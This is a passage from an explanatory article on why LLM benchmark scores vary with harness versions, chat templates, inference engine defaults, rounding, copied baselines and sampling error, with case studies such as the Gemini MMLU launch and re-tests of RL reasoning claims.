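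But the different scoring method may not explain the whole gap. LLaMA-30B and Falcon-40B have similar scores with the original code, but with lm-eval LLaMA-30B scored 12.7 points lower and Falcon-40B only 3.1 points lower. In *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, a discussion on the leaderboard's website, users traced the low scores to a fault in how lm-eval split prompts and answers into tokens, which affected LLaMA models. One user estimated that a later version of the code would raise these models' scores by about 5 points on average and LLaMA-65B's score to 63.7%. The published scores do not show how much of the gap came from each cause.

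Another user in the discussion cited a fourth program, which gave LLaMA-65B about 63% and Falcon-40B 49%. The leaderboard team considered that program incorrect because it had the models write their answers, which the original code did not. But HELM also has models write their answers, and it gave Falcon-40B 57.1%, so some other difference must account for the eight-point gap between the two programs.

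Contributors to lm-eval then changed its MMLU task to match the original code, and the leaderboard team replaced the old results. Hugging Face had also considered a general rule of picking the program with the highest average score, on the grounds that it brings out the most ability. That rule would hardly have settled the choice here, since HELM and the original code averaged 42.6% and 42.3% over the eight models, with lm-eval at 40.2%.

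### What changes between releases

EleutherAI, the non-profit research group behind lm-eval, publishes notes with each release. The examples below come from its *lm-eval v0.4.2 Release Notes* (and the entries for older versions on the same page), its *Recent Releases of lm-eval*, and the v0.4.10 notes by Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues in *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness*.

| Setting | Change | Version |
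|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | Fixed at zero for a version of MATH whose prompt already has examples | 0.4.1 |
| Extractor | New rules for GSM8K and two other benchmarks | 0.4.2 |
| Stop sequences | The model's end-of-text token always included | 0.4.2 |
| Dataset | MMLU questions taken from a different online copy | 0.4.9 |
| Generation cap | Raised to 2,048 tokens for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU | 0.4.9 |
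| Temperature | Default set to zero for the engines vLLM and SGLang | 0.4.9 |
| Scoring | Error in the PMI-normalised accuracy corrected | 0.4.9 |
| Prompt | Repeated "Let's think step by step" removed from a reasoning benchmark | 0.4.9.1 |
| Choice of examples | Settings that the harness had failed to apply to the examples now work | 0.4.10 |

Most entries do not give the effect on scores, but two in v0.4.2 do. New prompts and extraction rules raised the score of Orca 2, a Microsoft model, from 0% to 42% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. On the English part of MGSM, a multilingual version of GSM8K, a similar change raised an unnamed model's score from 0% to 50%. In both cases the old version probably gave a score of 0% because it failed to find the model's answers.

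EleutherAI also reports that v0.4.0 sometimes cut answers short when it ran models through Hugging Face's software, because it handled stop sequences incorrectly. The next release, v0.4.1, fixed this. Scores from v0.4.0 on tasks with written answers may therefore be too low.

Correcting an error brings the score closer to what the evaluator meant to measure. The higher cap for MMLU-Pro instead replaced a legitimate setting that no longer suited models with long answers. The new source for MMLU may have no effect if the two copies contain the same questions. Still, any of these changes can cause a difference between old and new scores that has nothing to do with the models.

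One version of lm-eval can also contain several versions of the same benchmark. In v0.4.9, EleutherAI added separate GSM8K, ARC-Challenge and MMLU tasks that follow Meta's methods for testing Llama models. The next release adjusted HumanEval so that Llama 3.1 70B would get its official score. These changes make Meta's results easier to reproduce, but a reader who sees only "GSM8K, lm-eval v0.4.9" cannot tell which task the evaluator ran.

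Other releases add options for new kinds of model. The August 2025 release, described in EleutherAI's *lm-eval v0.4.9.1 Release Notes* (2025), can remove a reasoning model's working from the output before scoring. Otherwise, an extractor might pick out an answer that the model gave in its working but later rejected.

Each lm-eval task has its own version number, separate from the harness's. EleutherAI raises this number when it fixes an existing task, as its v0.4.5 notes show, and it reminded users to report task versions as early as v0.2.0. Task versions help users spot a new prompt or extractor, but changes elsewhere in the harness, such as to the default temperature for vLLM, can affect a score without changing the task.

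### One model under three versions

In September 2024, a user asked lm-eval's developers why Llama 3.1 8B Instruct got different scores on GPQA depending on the version of the harness (sorobedio, 2024, *Which version to use*). GPQA is a set of science questions, and GPQA-Diamond is the smallest and hardest of its three versions.

| lm-eval version | GPQA-Diamond | GPQA main | GPQA extended |
|---|---|---|---|
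| 0.4.2 | 28.8% | 28.1% | 26.4% |
| 0.4.3 | 28.8% | 28.1% | 30.2% |
| 0.4.4 | 36.4% | 32.1% | 32.4% |

All three releases listed the tasks as version 1. In v0.4.4, sorobedio's own model did well, but in v0.4.2 it scored below the original Llama model.

A developer of lm-eval tried to reproduce the problem by running the then-current code and the branch used for the leaderboard. Both gave 31.3% on GPQA-Diamond, and the other two scores differed by no more than 0.2 points. But the developer had left out the chat template and used a different 16-bit number format. A difference in how the versions handled chat templates could explain both sets of results, since it would not show up in a test without one. This is a guess, because nobody reran the original command before the discussion ended.

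The rise on GPQA-Diamond is a net change of 15 questions out of 198. The model was often close to guessing, which would score about 25% on these four-option questions, so small changes in the prompt could easily change its answers. A difference this large would be more surprising on a test where the model strongly favored one option on most questions.

### Defaults that depend on other settings

Chat templates are a common source of differences between versions. When EleutherAI introduced them in v0.4.3, it also added an option to present each few-shot example as its own conversation turn. In later versions, applying a chat template turns this option on automatically. Singh discovered this in v0.4.12, after the option had changed the prompts in an experiment where nobody had set it. According to the lm-evaluation-harness user guide *Chat Templates*, evaluators who want the examples in one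 message have to turn the option off explicitly.

The template also removes the space between the prompt and the answer. EleutherAI changed how the harness handles this in v0.4.6 and listed the change as incompatible with earlier versions in its notes for v0.4.7. This can matter in multiple-choice tests because the space affects which token represents the answer letter.

Singh measured the effect of such choices by running Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 200 GSM8K questions with the flexible extractor. The baseline used a chat template with three examples in one message.

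| Set-up | Accuracy | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat template, three examples in one message | 57.5% | – | – |
| Chat template, three examples as separate turns | 51.5% | 30 | 18 |
| No chat template, three examples | 47.5% | 42 | 22 |
| lm-eval's defaults (no chat template, five examples) | 49.5% | 38 | 22 |

Using separate turns lowered the score by 6 points. This could be chance, since 48 answers changed and an even split would have been 24 gained and 24 lost. The 10-point loss from removing the template is harder to attribute to chance.

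On 400 MMLU questions without examples, removing the template had the opposite effect and raised the same model's score from 41.5% to 46.0%. Neither choice is best for every benchmark, even for one small model. The command does not show which layout the harness used, so an evaluator has to look at a finished prompt to be sure.

### Freezing an old version

A leaderboard can avoid differences between versions by not updating its harness. The first Open LLM Leaderboard did this for about a year, which kept its scores comparable but left known faults unfixed. One fault was that the harness stopped generation at a colon, which cut off many GSM8K answers in the middle of the working.

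In 2024, ArkaAbacus, in *GSM8K Evaluation has a serious bug/oversight*, asked the leaderboard team to update and gave scores with and without the colon as a stop sequence:

| Model | With the colon | Without the colon |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 85.8% | 90.9% |
| Smaug-Llama-3-70B | 67.8% | 88.9% |

Smaug, a further-trained version of the Llama model, appears to have lost 18 points of mathematical ability in that training when the colon is present, but the gap falls to 2 points when it is removed. ArkaAbacus ran these tests, and Smaug comes from Abacus.AI, the company that published the corrected code, so an independent test would be useful. The leaderboard team did confirm the fault itself and added that it mostly affects models that write more.

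The team said it had frozen the harness to test every model in exactly the same way. It had seen that the old version raised scores on some tasks and lowered them on others, so it expected the overall ranking to be fair.

That would be true only if each model gained about as much on some tasks as it lost on others. The colon lowered Smaug's GSM8K score by 21.1 points and the Llama model's by 5.1. This lowers their averages over the leaderboard's six benchmarks by 3.5 and 0.9 points. Nothing suggests that the other five benchmarks would make up the difference, so giving every model the same test can still put some at a disadvantage because of their writing habits.

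Freezing the version also creates a mismatch with everyone who uses a newer one. In *The lm-evaluation-harness results are different from the leaderboard results*, jisukim8873 used the right number of examples for all six benchmarks but could not reproduce the leaderboard's scores. The leaderboard team replied that lm-eval's calculations had changed quite a lot over the past year and asked about the user's version, which was not the one the leaderboard used.

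For the second leaderboard, the team tried to separate its tests from the rest of the harness. According to EleutherAI's *Leaderboard evaluations*, lm-eval has a special group of tasks that should stay unchanged over time. But sorobedio reported that scores on tasks in this group still changed with the harness version, although the developer's runs did not show the same effect.

Outside events can also force a change to a frozen task. In v0.4.9, contributors limited a new copy of the leaderboard's MATH dataset to level 5, the hardest, since the task would otherwise have included easier problems under the same name. The same release changed which part of ARC supplies the few-shot examples in lm-eval's copy of the first leaderboard's tasks.

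Freezing the harness version works well for a short competition in which everyone knows the faults in advance, but over a year it favours models that happen to suit the old code. A leaderboard that can't re-run thousands of models could still run a small, varied sample in the new version and publish both sets of scores. This would at least show which kinds of model the old version puts at a disadvantage.

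### Switching between harnesses

Switching harnesses changes many settings at once. Hochlehnert and colleagues compared LightEval with Evalchemy, a harness that several developers of reasoning models use. They kept the model, hardware, sampling settings and random seeds the same, and averaged three runs on AIME 2024. The smallest DeepSeek-R1-Distill model scored 26.6% in both harnesses, but S1.1-7B scored 22.2% in LightEval and 17.7% in Evalchemy.

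The 4.5-point gap for S1.1-7B amounts to only about four answers, because three runs of a 30-question test produce 90 in total. The researchers later ran the same model ten times in LightEval, where it averaged 19.0% with a standard deviation of 3.2 points between runs. With that much variation, two averages of three runs would differ by 4.5 points or more about one time in twelve by chance. Using the same random seeds does not remove this variation, because the same seed leads to different text once the prompts differ.

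The researchers describe such differences as generally small (1 to 2 points) but large enough to reorder models with similar scores. This description is reasonable, though two models are too few to show how large the effect usually is.

Some evidence also suggests that recent models depend less on the harness. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that developers' scores on GPQA-Diamond match those from independent runs, even though the prompts and temperatures differ. When Epoch AI tested such settings, scores varied about as much between repeated runs of one implementation as between different implementations.

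### Inference engines

Two evaluators who use the same harness version and send the same prompts to the same model can still get different scores if they use different inference engines. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) identified 200 engines and compared five popular ones (vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama) with transformers as the reference.

The researchers tested five models of 4 to 30 billion parameters on GSM8K, GPQA-Diamond, a coding benchmark and a test of factual knowledge. Every run used the same GPU type, 16-bit numbers, greedy decoding and one question at a time. They applied the chat template themselves so the engines could not use different ones. They allowed 2,048 tokens for standard models and 32,768 for reasoning models, and repeated each test with twelve random seeds.

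The table shows GSM8K scores for four of the engines, with the gap between the best and worst of all six in the last column:

| Model | transformers | SGLang | LMDeploy | Ollama | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 90.83% | 90.45% | 90.45% | 90.75% | 0.38 |
| Qwen3 30B | 91.74% | 91.74% | 91.79% | 91.81% | 0.09 |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | 94.39% | 94.31% | 94.01% | 94.01% | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.23% | 84.23% | 84.53% | 74.30% | 10.24 |
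| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 78.47% | 78.24% | 73.54% | 61.87% | 16.60 |

The engine made almost no difference to the three Qwen3 models' scores but changed the other two models' scores by 10 and 17 points. Pape and colleagues traced most of these large gaps to two default behaviours that change the prompt or the choice of tokens.

The first is an extra *beginning-of-sequence token*, a special marker that should appear once at the start of the input for some models. Ollama adds this marker even when the evaluator tells it to leave the prompt unchanged, and LMDeploy adds it for the DeepSeek model. The Llama and DeepSeek chat templates already use the marker, so the prompt probably contained it twice. Removing the extra one raised GSM8K accuracy by 8.34 points for Llama and 7.35 for DeepSeek in Ollama, and by 4.70 points for DeepSeek in LMDeploy. Qwen3 4B was unaffected because its template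 does not use the marker.

The second is a *repetition penalty*, which makes the model less likely to repeat tokens. Ollama applies a penalty of 1.1 by default, where 1.0 means none. The penalty may make a chat less monotonous, but a mathematical solution has to repeat its numbers. In the problem about Janet's ducks, the 9 eggs left over appear in the subtraction and again in the multiplication. Turning the penalty off raised GSM8K accuracy by 11.67 points for DeepSeek and 1.67 for Llama.

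For Llama, the two corrections add up to 10.0 points, almost exactly the 9.9-point gap between Ollama and transformers. For DeepSeek, they add up to 19.0 points, more than its 16.6-point gap, so the two effects probably overlap. Removing the extra marker also accounts for nearly all of DeepSeek's 4.9-point loss in LMDeploy.

Both defaults are faults in a benchmark, but an evaluator can correct them. They account for most of the study's headline figure of 16.6 points, so that figure overstates how much carefully configured engines differ. On GSM8K, the DeepSeek model's scores on the four engines without these faults were within 0.23 points of each other.

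An overall score can hide changes in the answers. The DeepSeek model gave different answers in Ollama and transformers to 27% of the GSM8K questions, more than 360 of 1,319. On GPQA-Diamond, its responses were on average over 9,000 tokens shorter in Ollama, so anyone studying how long the model reasons would also have reached a different result.

### Rounding differences

Even with identical prompts and no penalty, two engines can disagree because computers store numbers with limited precision. The result of an addition then depends on its order. In the 16-bit format that Pape and colleagues used, whole numbers between 2,048 and 4,096 are two apart, so 2,049 does not exist and rounds down to 2,048. This gives

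$$(2048 + 1) + 1 = 2048, \qquad 2048 + (1 + 1) = 2050.$$

A language model adds up many products for each token, and engines arrange these sums differently to save time. The resulting probabilities usually differ very little, and most engines stayed within about 1% of the reference. But if two tokens are almost equally likely, even a tiny difference can change which one greedy decoding picks. The tokens after that follow different text, so the two answers can become completely different. A long solution offers more chances for this to happen, which is one reason reasoning models are more affected.

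The researchers changed several time-saving features one at a time. *Prefix caching* stores and reuses the computation for text that several prompts share, such as the few-shot examples. The engine then processes each prompt in pieces, which changes the order in which it adds numbers. Turning prefix caching off raised the DeepSeek model's score on GPQA-Diamond by 3.54 points in Ollama and lowered it by 0.51 in llama.cpp. Turning off another feature, which records a series of GPU operations and replays them, changed GPQA-Diamond scores by up to 1.52 points.

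Scores can also differ because of how software breaks exact ties between tokens. The software under transformers always picks the token with the lower number in the vocabulary, while LMDeploy picks whichever one its parallel computation returns. Making LMDeploy follow the fixed rule lowered the DeepSeek model's score on GPQA-Diamond by 3.54 points. Tied tokens are equally likely and the change is a net seven questions out of 198, so the drop does not show that the fixed rule is worse.

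None of these features consistently raised or lowered scores. Unlike the extra marker and the repetition penalty, rounding has no correct setting, so an evaluator can only use the same engine each time or repeat the test and average the results.

Rounding can also make greedy decoding give different answers from run to run. Over twelve runs at temperature zero, Qwen3 Thinking 30B got the same GPQA-Diamond score every time with the transformers library, but its scores with vLLM had a spread of ±2.56 points. The score from a single greedy run can therefore be less precise than it appears.

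In 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark, the five models kept the order they had in transformers, mostly because their scores were far apart. The exception was on GPQA-Diamond, where Qwen3 4B led the DeepSeek model by 2.5 points in transformers but trailed it by 0.5 in LMDeploy. Models near the top of a leaderboard are often this close.

### Batch size and hardware

Engines save time by processing several questions together, and the number in each group is the *batch size*. Changing the batch size can affect the answers even though the questions are unrelated, because the engine may add numbers in a different order, which causes the same rounding differences. When Pape and colleagues raised the batch size from one to four, scores in vLLM and SGLang shifted slightly and the differences between engines remained.

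Batching can also expose bugs. Questions in a batch have different lengths, so some software fills out the shorter ones with *padding*, meaningless tokens that the model is supposed to ignore. If the code handles padding wrongly, the answer to one question depends on the length of the others in its batch. To tell a padding bug from the effects of rounding, evaluators can run the same questions at several batch sizes. Rounding should turn some answers right and others wrong, while a padding bug is more likely to push the score in one direction.

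An evaluator may not know the batch size, because lm-eval can choose it automatically to fit the GPU's memory. The same command can then use different batch sizes on different machines.

Hardware alone can change scores, since engines use different routines on different GPUs. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computer clusters with different GPUs and amounts of memory. On AIME 2024, scores varied by up to 8 points for OpenRS-1.5B and 6 points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B.

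Much of this variation was probably chance. The models sampled their answers, and in the main results both models' scores on this test had a standard deviation of about 6 points between runs. If each cluster's score was an average of ten runs, as in most of the experiments, the best and worst of five clusters would typically differ by 4 to 5 points even on identical hardware. The 6-point gap is close to that, and the 8-point gap is larger than chance would usually produce, but not by enough to tell how much the hardware contributed.

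Pape and colleagues avoided most of this noise by using greedy decoding. When they repeated their comparison on a different type of GPU, the largest gap between engines was 17.2 points, compared with 16.6 on the first. This suggests that the engines' software caused most of the gap, and that an evaluator who finds a 10-point difference should check the prompt and decoding defaults before the hardware.

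## What mixed settings do to comparisons between papers

Papers that introduce a model usually compare its scores with those of rival models in a table. The researchers run the new model themselves but often copy the rivals' scores from earlier papers, because rerunning a large model is expensive and sometimes impossible. The table then compares models tested under different settings, and part of the gap between their scores may come from those settings.

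The error probably favours the new model more often than its rivals. Researchers who get a surprisingly low score for their own model will look for a fault in the prompt or the extractor, but they have less reason to question a low score for a rival. Weak baselines are common in other fields too. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites a review of 76 papers that claimed machine learning could solve certain equations faster than standard numerical methods. In 60 of them, the researchers understated how well the standard methods perform.

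### The Gemini launch

*Introducing Gemini* (Pichai and Hassabis, December 2023) announced that Google's Gemini Ultra was the first model to outperform human experts on MMLU, with a score of 90.0%. Google's product page compared this with 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4, which it labelled "5-shot* (reported)". According to small print on the page, evaluations of earlier models used different prompting techniques.

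Google's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), explains that Ultra reached 90.0% with a method called uncertainty routing. The model wrote 32 worked solutions to each question. If enough of them reached the same answer, that answer counted. Otherwise the harness used the model's greedy answer, given without any working. Google chose the required level of agreement for each model using a separate set of questions.

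The report also has scores for both models under the same methods:

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Ultra's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch comparison (routing for Ultra, 5-shot for GPT-4) | 90.04% | 86.4% | +3.64 |
| 32 solutions with routing | 90.04% | 87.29% | +2.75 |
| 32 solutions without routing | 85.0% | About 87.3% | About −2.3 |
| 5-shot | 83.7% | 86.4% | −2.7 |
| Greedy answer without working | 84.0% | 84.2% | −0.2 |

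Ultra scores higher than GPT-4 under only one of the four shared methods, which Google introduced in the same report. Routing added 5 points to Ultra's score and almost nothing to GPT-4's, possibly because Ultra's 32 solutions disagreed more often on questions that its greedy answer got right.

GPT-4's score rose from 86.4% to 87.29% when Google tested it with routing, so the copied score accounts for only 0.89 points of the 3.64-point lead. The larger problem is that the launch comparison did not show how much the result depended on the method. GPT-4 was ahead when both models were scored 5-shot.

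Elsewhere in the report, Google avoided a misleading comparison on MATH by running its own test of GPT-4. An outside team had measured 50.3% for GPT-4, but Google got 52.9% with four examples in the prompt. Gemini Ultra scored 53.2%, so using the outside score would have increased its lead from 0.3 points to 2.9.

The GSM8K results mix more settings. Ultra's 94.4% uses a majority vote over 32 answers, while GPT-4's 92.0% comes from a version with further training, prompted with five examples. Claude 2's prompt had no examples and Grok 1's had eight.

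### Shifts that reorder models

Some settings raise or lower every model's score by about the same amount, while others help one model more than another. For models $A$ and $B$ and settings $c$ and $d$, the difference in their effects is

$$I = \big[s(A,c) - s(A,d)\big] - \big[s(B,c) - s(B,d)\big].$$

If $I$ is zero, the gap between the models is the same under both settings. Each paper that tests both models under one setting will rank them correctly, and only a table that mixes the settings will be wrong. For example, if a new extractor adds 5 points to every model's score, a model scored with it will appear 5 points better than an equally good model scored with the old one.

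If $I$ is large, changing the settings for both models can change which one wins, even if the two always share the same settings. Switching from 5-shot to routing raised Ultra's MMLU score by 6.34 points and GPT-4's by 0.89, so $I$ is 5.45 points. The switch turned Ultra's deficit of 2.7 points into a lead of 2.75.

To check whether a ranking holds beyond one set-up, an evaluator has to run both models under at least two reasonable settings.

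### Re-testing claims about reinforcement learning

In early 2025, many research groups reported that *reinforcement learning* (RL) had made small models better at mathematics. In this kind of training, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and the training makes successful attempts more likely. The groups used different harnesses, temperatures, generation caps and numbers of runs, so their results were hard to compare.

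Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested these models on six mathematics benchmarks, using one version of LightEval, one type of GPU and the best sampling settings for each model. They ran AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023 ten times each and the three larger benchmarks three times each, with different random seeds.

They chose ten runs because single runs had proved unreliable. When they ran nine models 20 times each, AIME 2024 scores varied widely from seed to seed, with a reported standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. In their final results, however, the standard deviation on this test is below 9 points for every model. The higher figure may describe the gap between the best and worst runs.

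The table shows results for models that started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B. The number after each ± is the standard deviation between runs.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B, before RL | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 | 85.1 ± 0.8 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 | 84.1 ± 0.2 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 | 86.6 ± 1.9 |
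| II-Thought | 32.0 ± 5.9 | 24.0 ± 4.1 | 86.6 ± 0.6 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | 87.9 ± 1.2 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 ± 1.0 |

The Open-RS paper reported gains of 10 to 15% on several benchmarks, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. They also found none for STILL-3 or Light-R1, a larger model. II-Thought and FastCuRL improved on AIME 2024, but the gains did not clearly carry over to AIME 2025. Only DeepScaleR improved reliably across the benchmarks.

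Some of these conclusions seem too certain. An average of ten runs is typically off by 1.5 to 2 points, so STILL-3's 6-point gain on AIME 2024 is probably more than run-to-run noise. FastCuRL is also within 3.3 points of DeepScaleR on every benchmark, and the largest gap, on AIME 2025, is equivalent to one question.

Gains were larger for models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
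|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20.7% | 8.7% | 64.3% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 22.7% | 10.7% | 76.9% |
| LIMR | 30.7% | 7.8% | 76.5% |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0% | 8.8% | 79.4% |
| Qwen's own instruction-tuned model | 15.7% | 10.7% | 82.9% |

The 12- to 15-point gains on MATH-500 persisted in the re-test. LIMR's 10-point gain and Oat-Zero's 7-point gain on AIME 2024 both disappeared on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues see this as overfitting to the older test, which can happen if developers use that test to choose between versions of their model.

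On MATH-500, Qwen's instruction-tuned model beat all three RL models. Open Reasoner Zero, an RL model that started from a different Qwen base model, clearly beat its instruction-tuned counterpart on five of six benchmarks but scored lower on the Minerva test, 31.6% to 34.9%. These results don't quite support Hochlehnert and colleagues' claim that it was the one RL model to beat its instruction-tuned counterpart by a wide margin on every benchmark.

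### Understated baselines

A baseline can also be too low when researchers measure it themselves. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared RL papers. In most of them, the score before RL was well below the same model's score in Qwen's official reports or in Hochlehnert and colleagues' re-test. In several, the model scored lower after RL than the original model did in these other evaluations.

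RL may mostly have taught the models to cope with the evaluation's format. If so, a better prompt, answer extractor, temperature or generation cap could produce the same gain without any training.

One of the seven papers is *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025). It reports large gains on MATH-500 after training on a single problem:

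| Model | Before RL | After RL on one problem | Before RL, in Hochlehnert and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.0% | 73.6% | 51.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.0% | 79.4% | 64.3% |

With the higher baselines, the gains would shrink from 37.6 to 21.9 points and from 28.4 to 15.1. But this calculation also mixes settings. The better settings might raise the scores after RL too, and if they raised them by as many points as the baselines, the original gains would be right. Finding out requires testing the models from before and after RL under the better settings.

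Other results in the same paper suggest that much of the gain comes from format. Wang, Yang and colleagues trained the 1.5B model for 20 steps on an objective that only encourages varied output and never checks an answer. Its MATH-500 score rose from 36.0% to 63.4%, which is 27.4 points of the 37.6-point gain. They also trained the instruction-tuned version, which presumably already used the format, on one problem. Its score rose only from 73.4% to 74.6%, though it also had less room to improve.

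In the October 2025 version of their paper, the researchers attribute much of the gain to format correction, both in training on some single problems and in training on the full dataset. They maintain that certain problems also teach the model something besides format.

Two smaller choices also favoured the trained models. The training software saved them in a 32-bit number format, while the baseline was the original 16-bit model. The untrained 1.5B model scored 36.0% in the 16-bit format and 39.6% in the 32-bit format. The researchers also saved a version of each model every 20 steps and reported the one with the best average on the test benchmarks, which gave the trained models many chances to score well by luck.

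The dispute was sharpest over *Spurious Rewards*, another of the seven papers. According to Gupta and Joshi, rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, while rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points. Random rewards had little effect on Llama models' scores or lowered them.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) traces part of the gain to the chat template. The official template greatly lowered the base model's score, and RL mostly brought it back to the base model's score without a template. The paper suggests that this level reflects memory of the test problems. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with only 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. They consider the cause of the gains from random rewards an open question.

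To test the format explanation, Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, generated answers with models before and after RL and scored the same answers with different extractors. Some extractors came from public code and looked mainly for an answer in a LaTeX box or another fixed place. Lyu's own extractor accepted an answer in a box or in a sentence such as "The correct answer is B".

The main result covers four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models trained on mathematics and tested on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge. RL appeared to raise accuracy by an average of 22.5 points with the public extractors, but the gain was 4.0 points with Lyu's extractor. About 82% of the apparent gain therefore came from a change in how the models wrote their answers. Among the answers that Lyu's extractor could parse, 58.3% contained a box after RL, up from 26.6% before.

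The result did not depend much on Lyu's extractor. Format accounted for 77% of the gain when language models read a sample of the responses instead, and for 79% when the prompt asked for a boxed answer.

These percentages do not apply directly to published scores, because Lyu chose the prompts and used some extractors on benchmarks they were not written for. The main percentage also leaves out comparisons with no clear gain, and including them lowers it to 75%. One pair of 32-billion-parameter models showed almost no format effect. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, the 7-billion-parameter models nearly always put their answers in the box before and after RL, so extractors that read the box showed almost no format gain.

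Lyu's results show that a comparison can still be unfair when the settings are identical. Each public extractor applied the same rule to both models but missed more of the correct answers from the model before RL.

### How much could be chance

Even with fair settings, a score is an estimate from a limited number of questions. If a model gets a share $p$ of $n$ questions right, the *standard error* of its score is

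$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For GSM8K, which has 1,319 questions, the standard error at 90% accuracy is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1 / 1319} = 0.0083$, or about 0.8 percentage points. A score usually falls within two standard errors of the model's true accuracy on questions of this kind.

For two models with similar accuracy and independent errors, the standard error of the gap is about 1.4 times as large. The last column shows the gap that chance alone would exceed only 5% of the time:

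| Benchmark | Questions | Accuracy | Standard error | Gap needed to rule out chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 90% | 0.8 points | 2.3 points |
| HumanEval | 164 | 80% | 3.1 points | 8.7 points |
| AIME | 30 | 50% | 9.1 points | 25.3 points |

The standard error includes two sources of random variation. A different set of 30 AIME problems might be easier or harder for the model, and the model may answer the same problem differently in another run.

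Repeating the test reduces only the variation between runs. For R1-Distill-1.5B on AIME 2024, the formula gives a total standard error of 8.3 points, and the measured variation between runs was 4.8 points. The squares of the two parts add up to the square of the total, so the choice of problems accounts for about 6.7 points. Averaging ten runs lowers the total from 8.3 to about 6.9 points. Ten runs are therefore useful for comparing two models on these 30 problems, but they do not give a precise measure of ability in competition mathematics.

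Averaging over repeated runs does not remove the effect of a setting. If a faulty extractor misses 5% of the answers, it will miss about 5% in every run, so the average of a hundred runs will be precise but still contain that error.

Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonBENCH*, saw this difference when they ran each test 30 times. Correcting prompts and extractors changed the average score but not how much scores varied between runs. Scores still varied with the temperature set to zero. On one question-answering test, OpenAI's o4-mini outscored its nearest rival, Claude Haiku 4.5, in 88% of the paired runs, so about one in eight comparisons based on a single run of each model would fail to put o4-mini ahead.

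### Comparing answers question by question

Since both models answered the same questions, a more sensitive method is a *paired comparison*, which counts only the questions that exactly one model got right. Many questions are easy enough for both models or too hard for either, and these don't help determine which model is better.

If $b$ questions went to the first model alone and $c$ to the second alone, the gap in accuracy is $(b-c)/n$. Its standard error is roughly

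$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} \approx \frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}.$$

Suppose two models score about 90% on GSM8K. The first solves 46 questions that the second misses, and the second solves 26 that the first misses, so the first leads by 20 questions, or 1.5 points. The paired standard error is $\sqrt{72}/1319$, or 0.64 points, so the lead is 2.4 standard errors, which chance would rarely produce. Without pairing the results by question, the standard error of the gap is about 1.2 points, and the same lead could easily be due to chance.

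Pairing also reduces the number of questions needed to show that two models are equally good. Singh calculated that showing a compressed model is within 2 points of the original on GSM8K typically takes 1,184 questions with pairing and 2,671 without. The benchmark has 1,319, so only the paired test is feasible. These numbers assume that the models are equally accurate, and a real difference would raise them.

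A score copied from another paper can't be used to compare two models question by question, because it doesn't show which questions the model got right. Total scores can also hide large changes in which questions are answered correctly. Singh compared compressed models with their originals in 1,707 public test results, and the typical number of answers that changed between right and wrong was about five times the net change in accuracy. The two scores were identical in 145 cases, but in 128 of these the models got different questions right.

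Changing settings can affect which individual answers are marked right about as much as compression does. In Singh's small exploratory test on 200 GSM8K questions, compressing Qwen2.5-1.5B flipped an average of 28.7% of its answers between right and wrong. The four settings changes flipped between 0.84 times as many answers (giving worked examples as separate chat turns) and 1.59 times as many (using the strict extractor).

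The range applies to one small model on one benchmark, and Singh did not plan this part of the study in advance. The model's answers also seem unusually easy to change, since compression typically changed only 7.7% of GSM8K answers in Singh's collection of public results. Fewer of a stronger model's answers would probably change under either treatment, and the ratio could be higher or lower.

### Do strong models still depend on settings?

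Much of this evidence comes from small or old models, and settings may no longer matter much for strong ones. The best support for this is Epoch AI's test of prompts and temperatures on GPQA-Diamond. The average score of gpt-oss at high reasoning effort ranged from 74% to 80% across these settings, a spread that could be due to chance.

This makes a very large prompt effect unlikely for this model, but a moderate one could have gone unnoticed. With 198 questions and 77% accuracy, a single run has a standard error of 3 points. Singh calculates that showing two versions of a model are within 2 points of each other on GPQA typically requires 749 questions.

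The test also covers only two settings and leaves out the generation cap, the extractor, the inference engine and, for agents, the scaffold, which Epoch AI says affects weaker models most.

The programming interface an evaluator uses to connect to a model can also affect its score. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer interface instead of the standard one. The developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test in which an agent deals with a customer played by another language model. The choice of that second model can also change the score.

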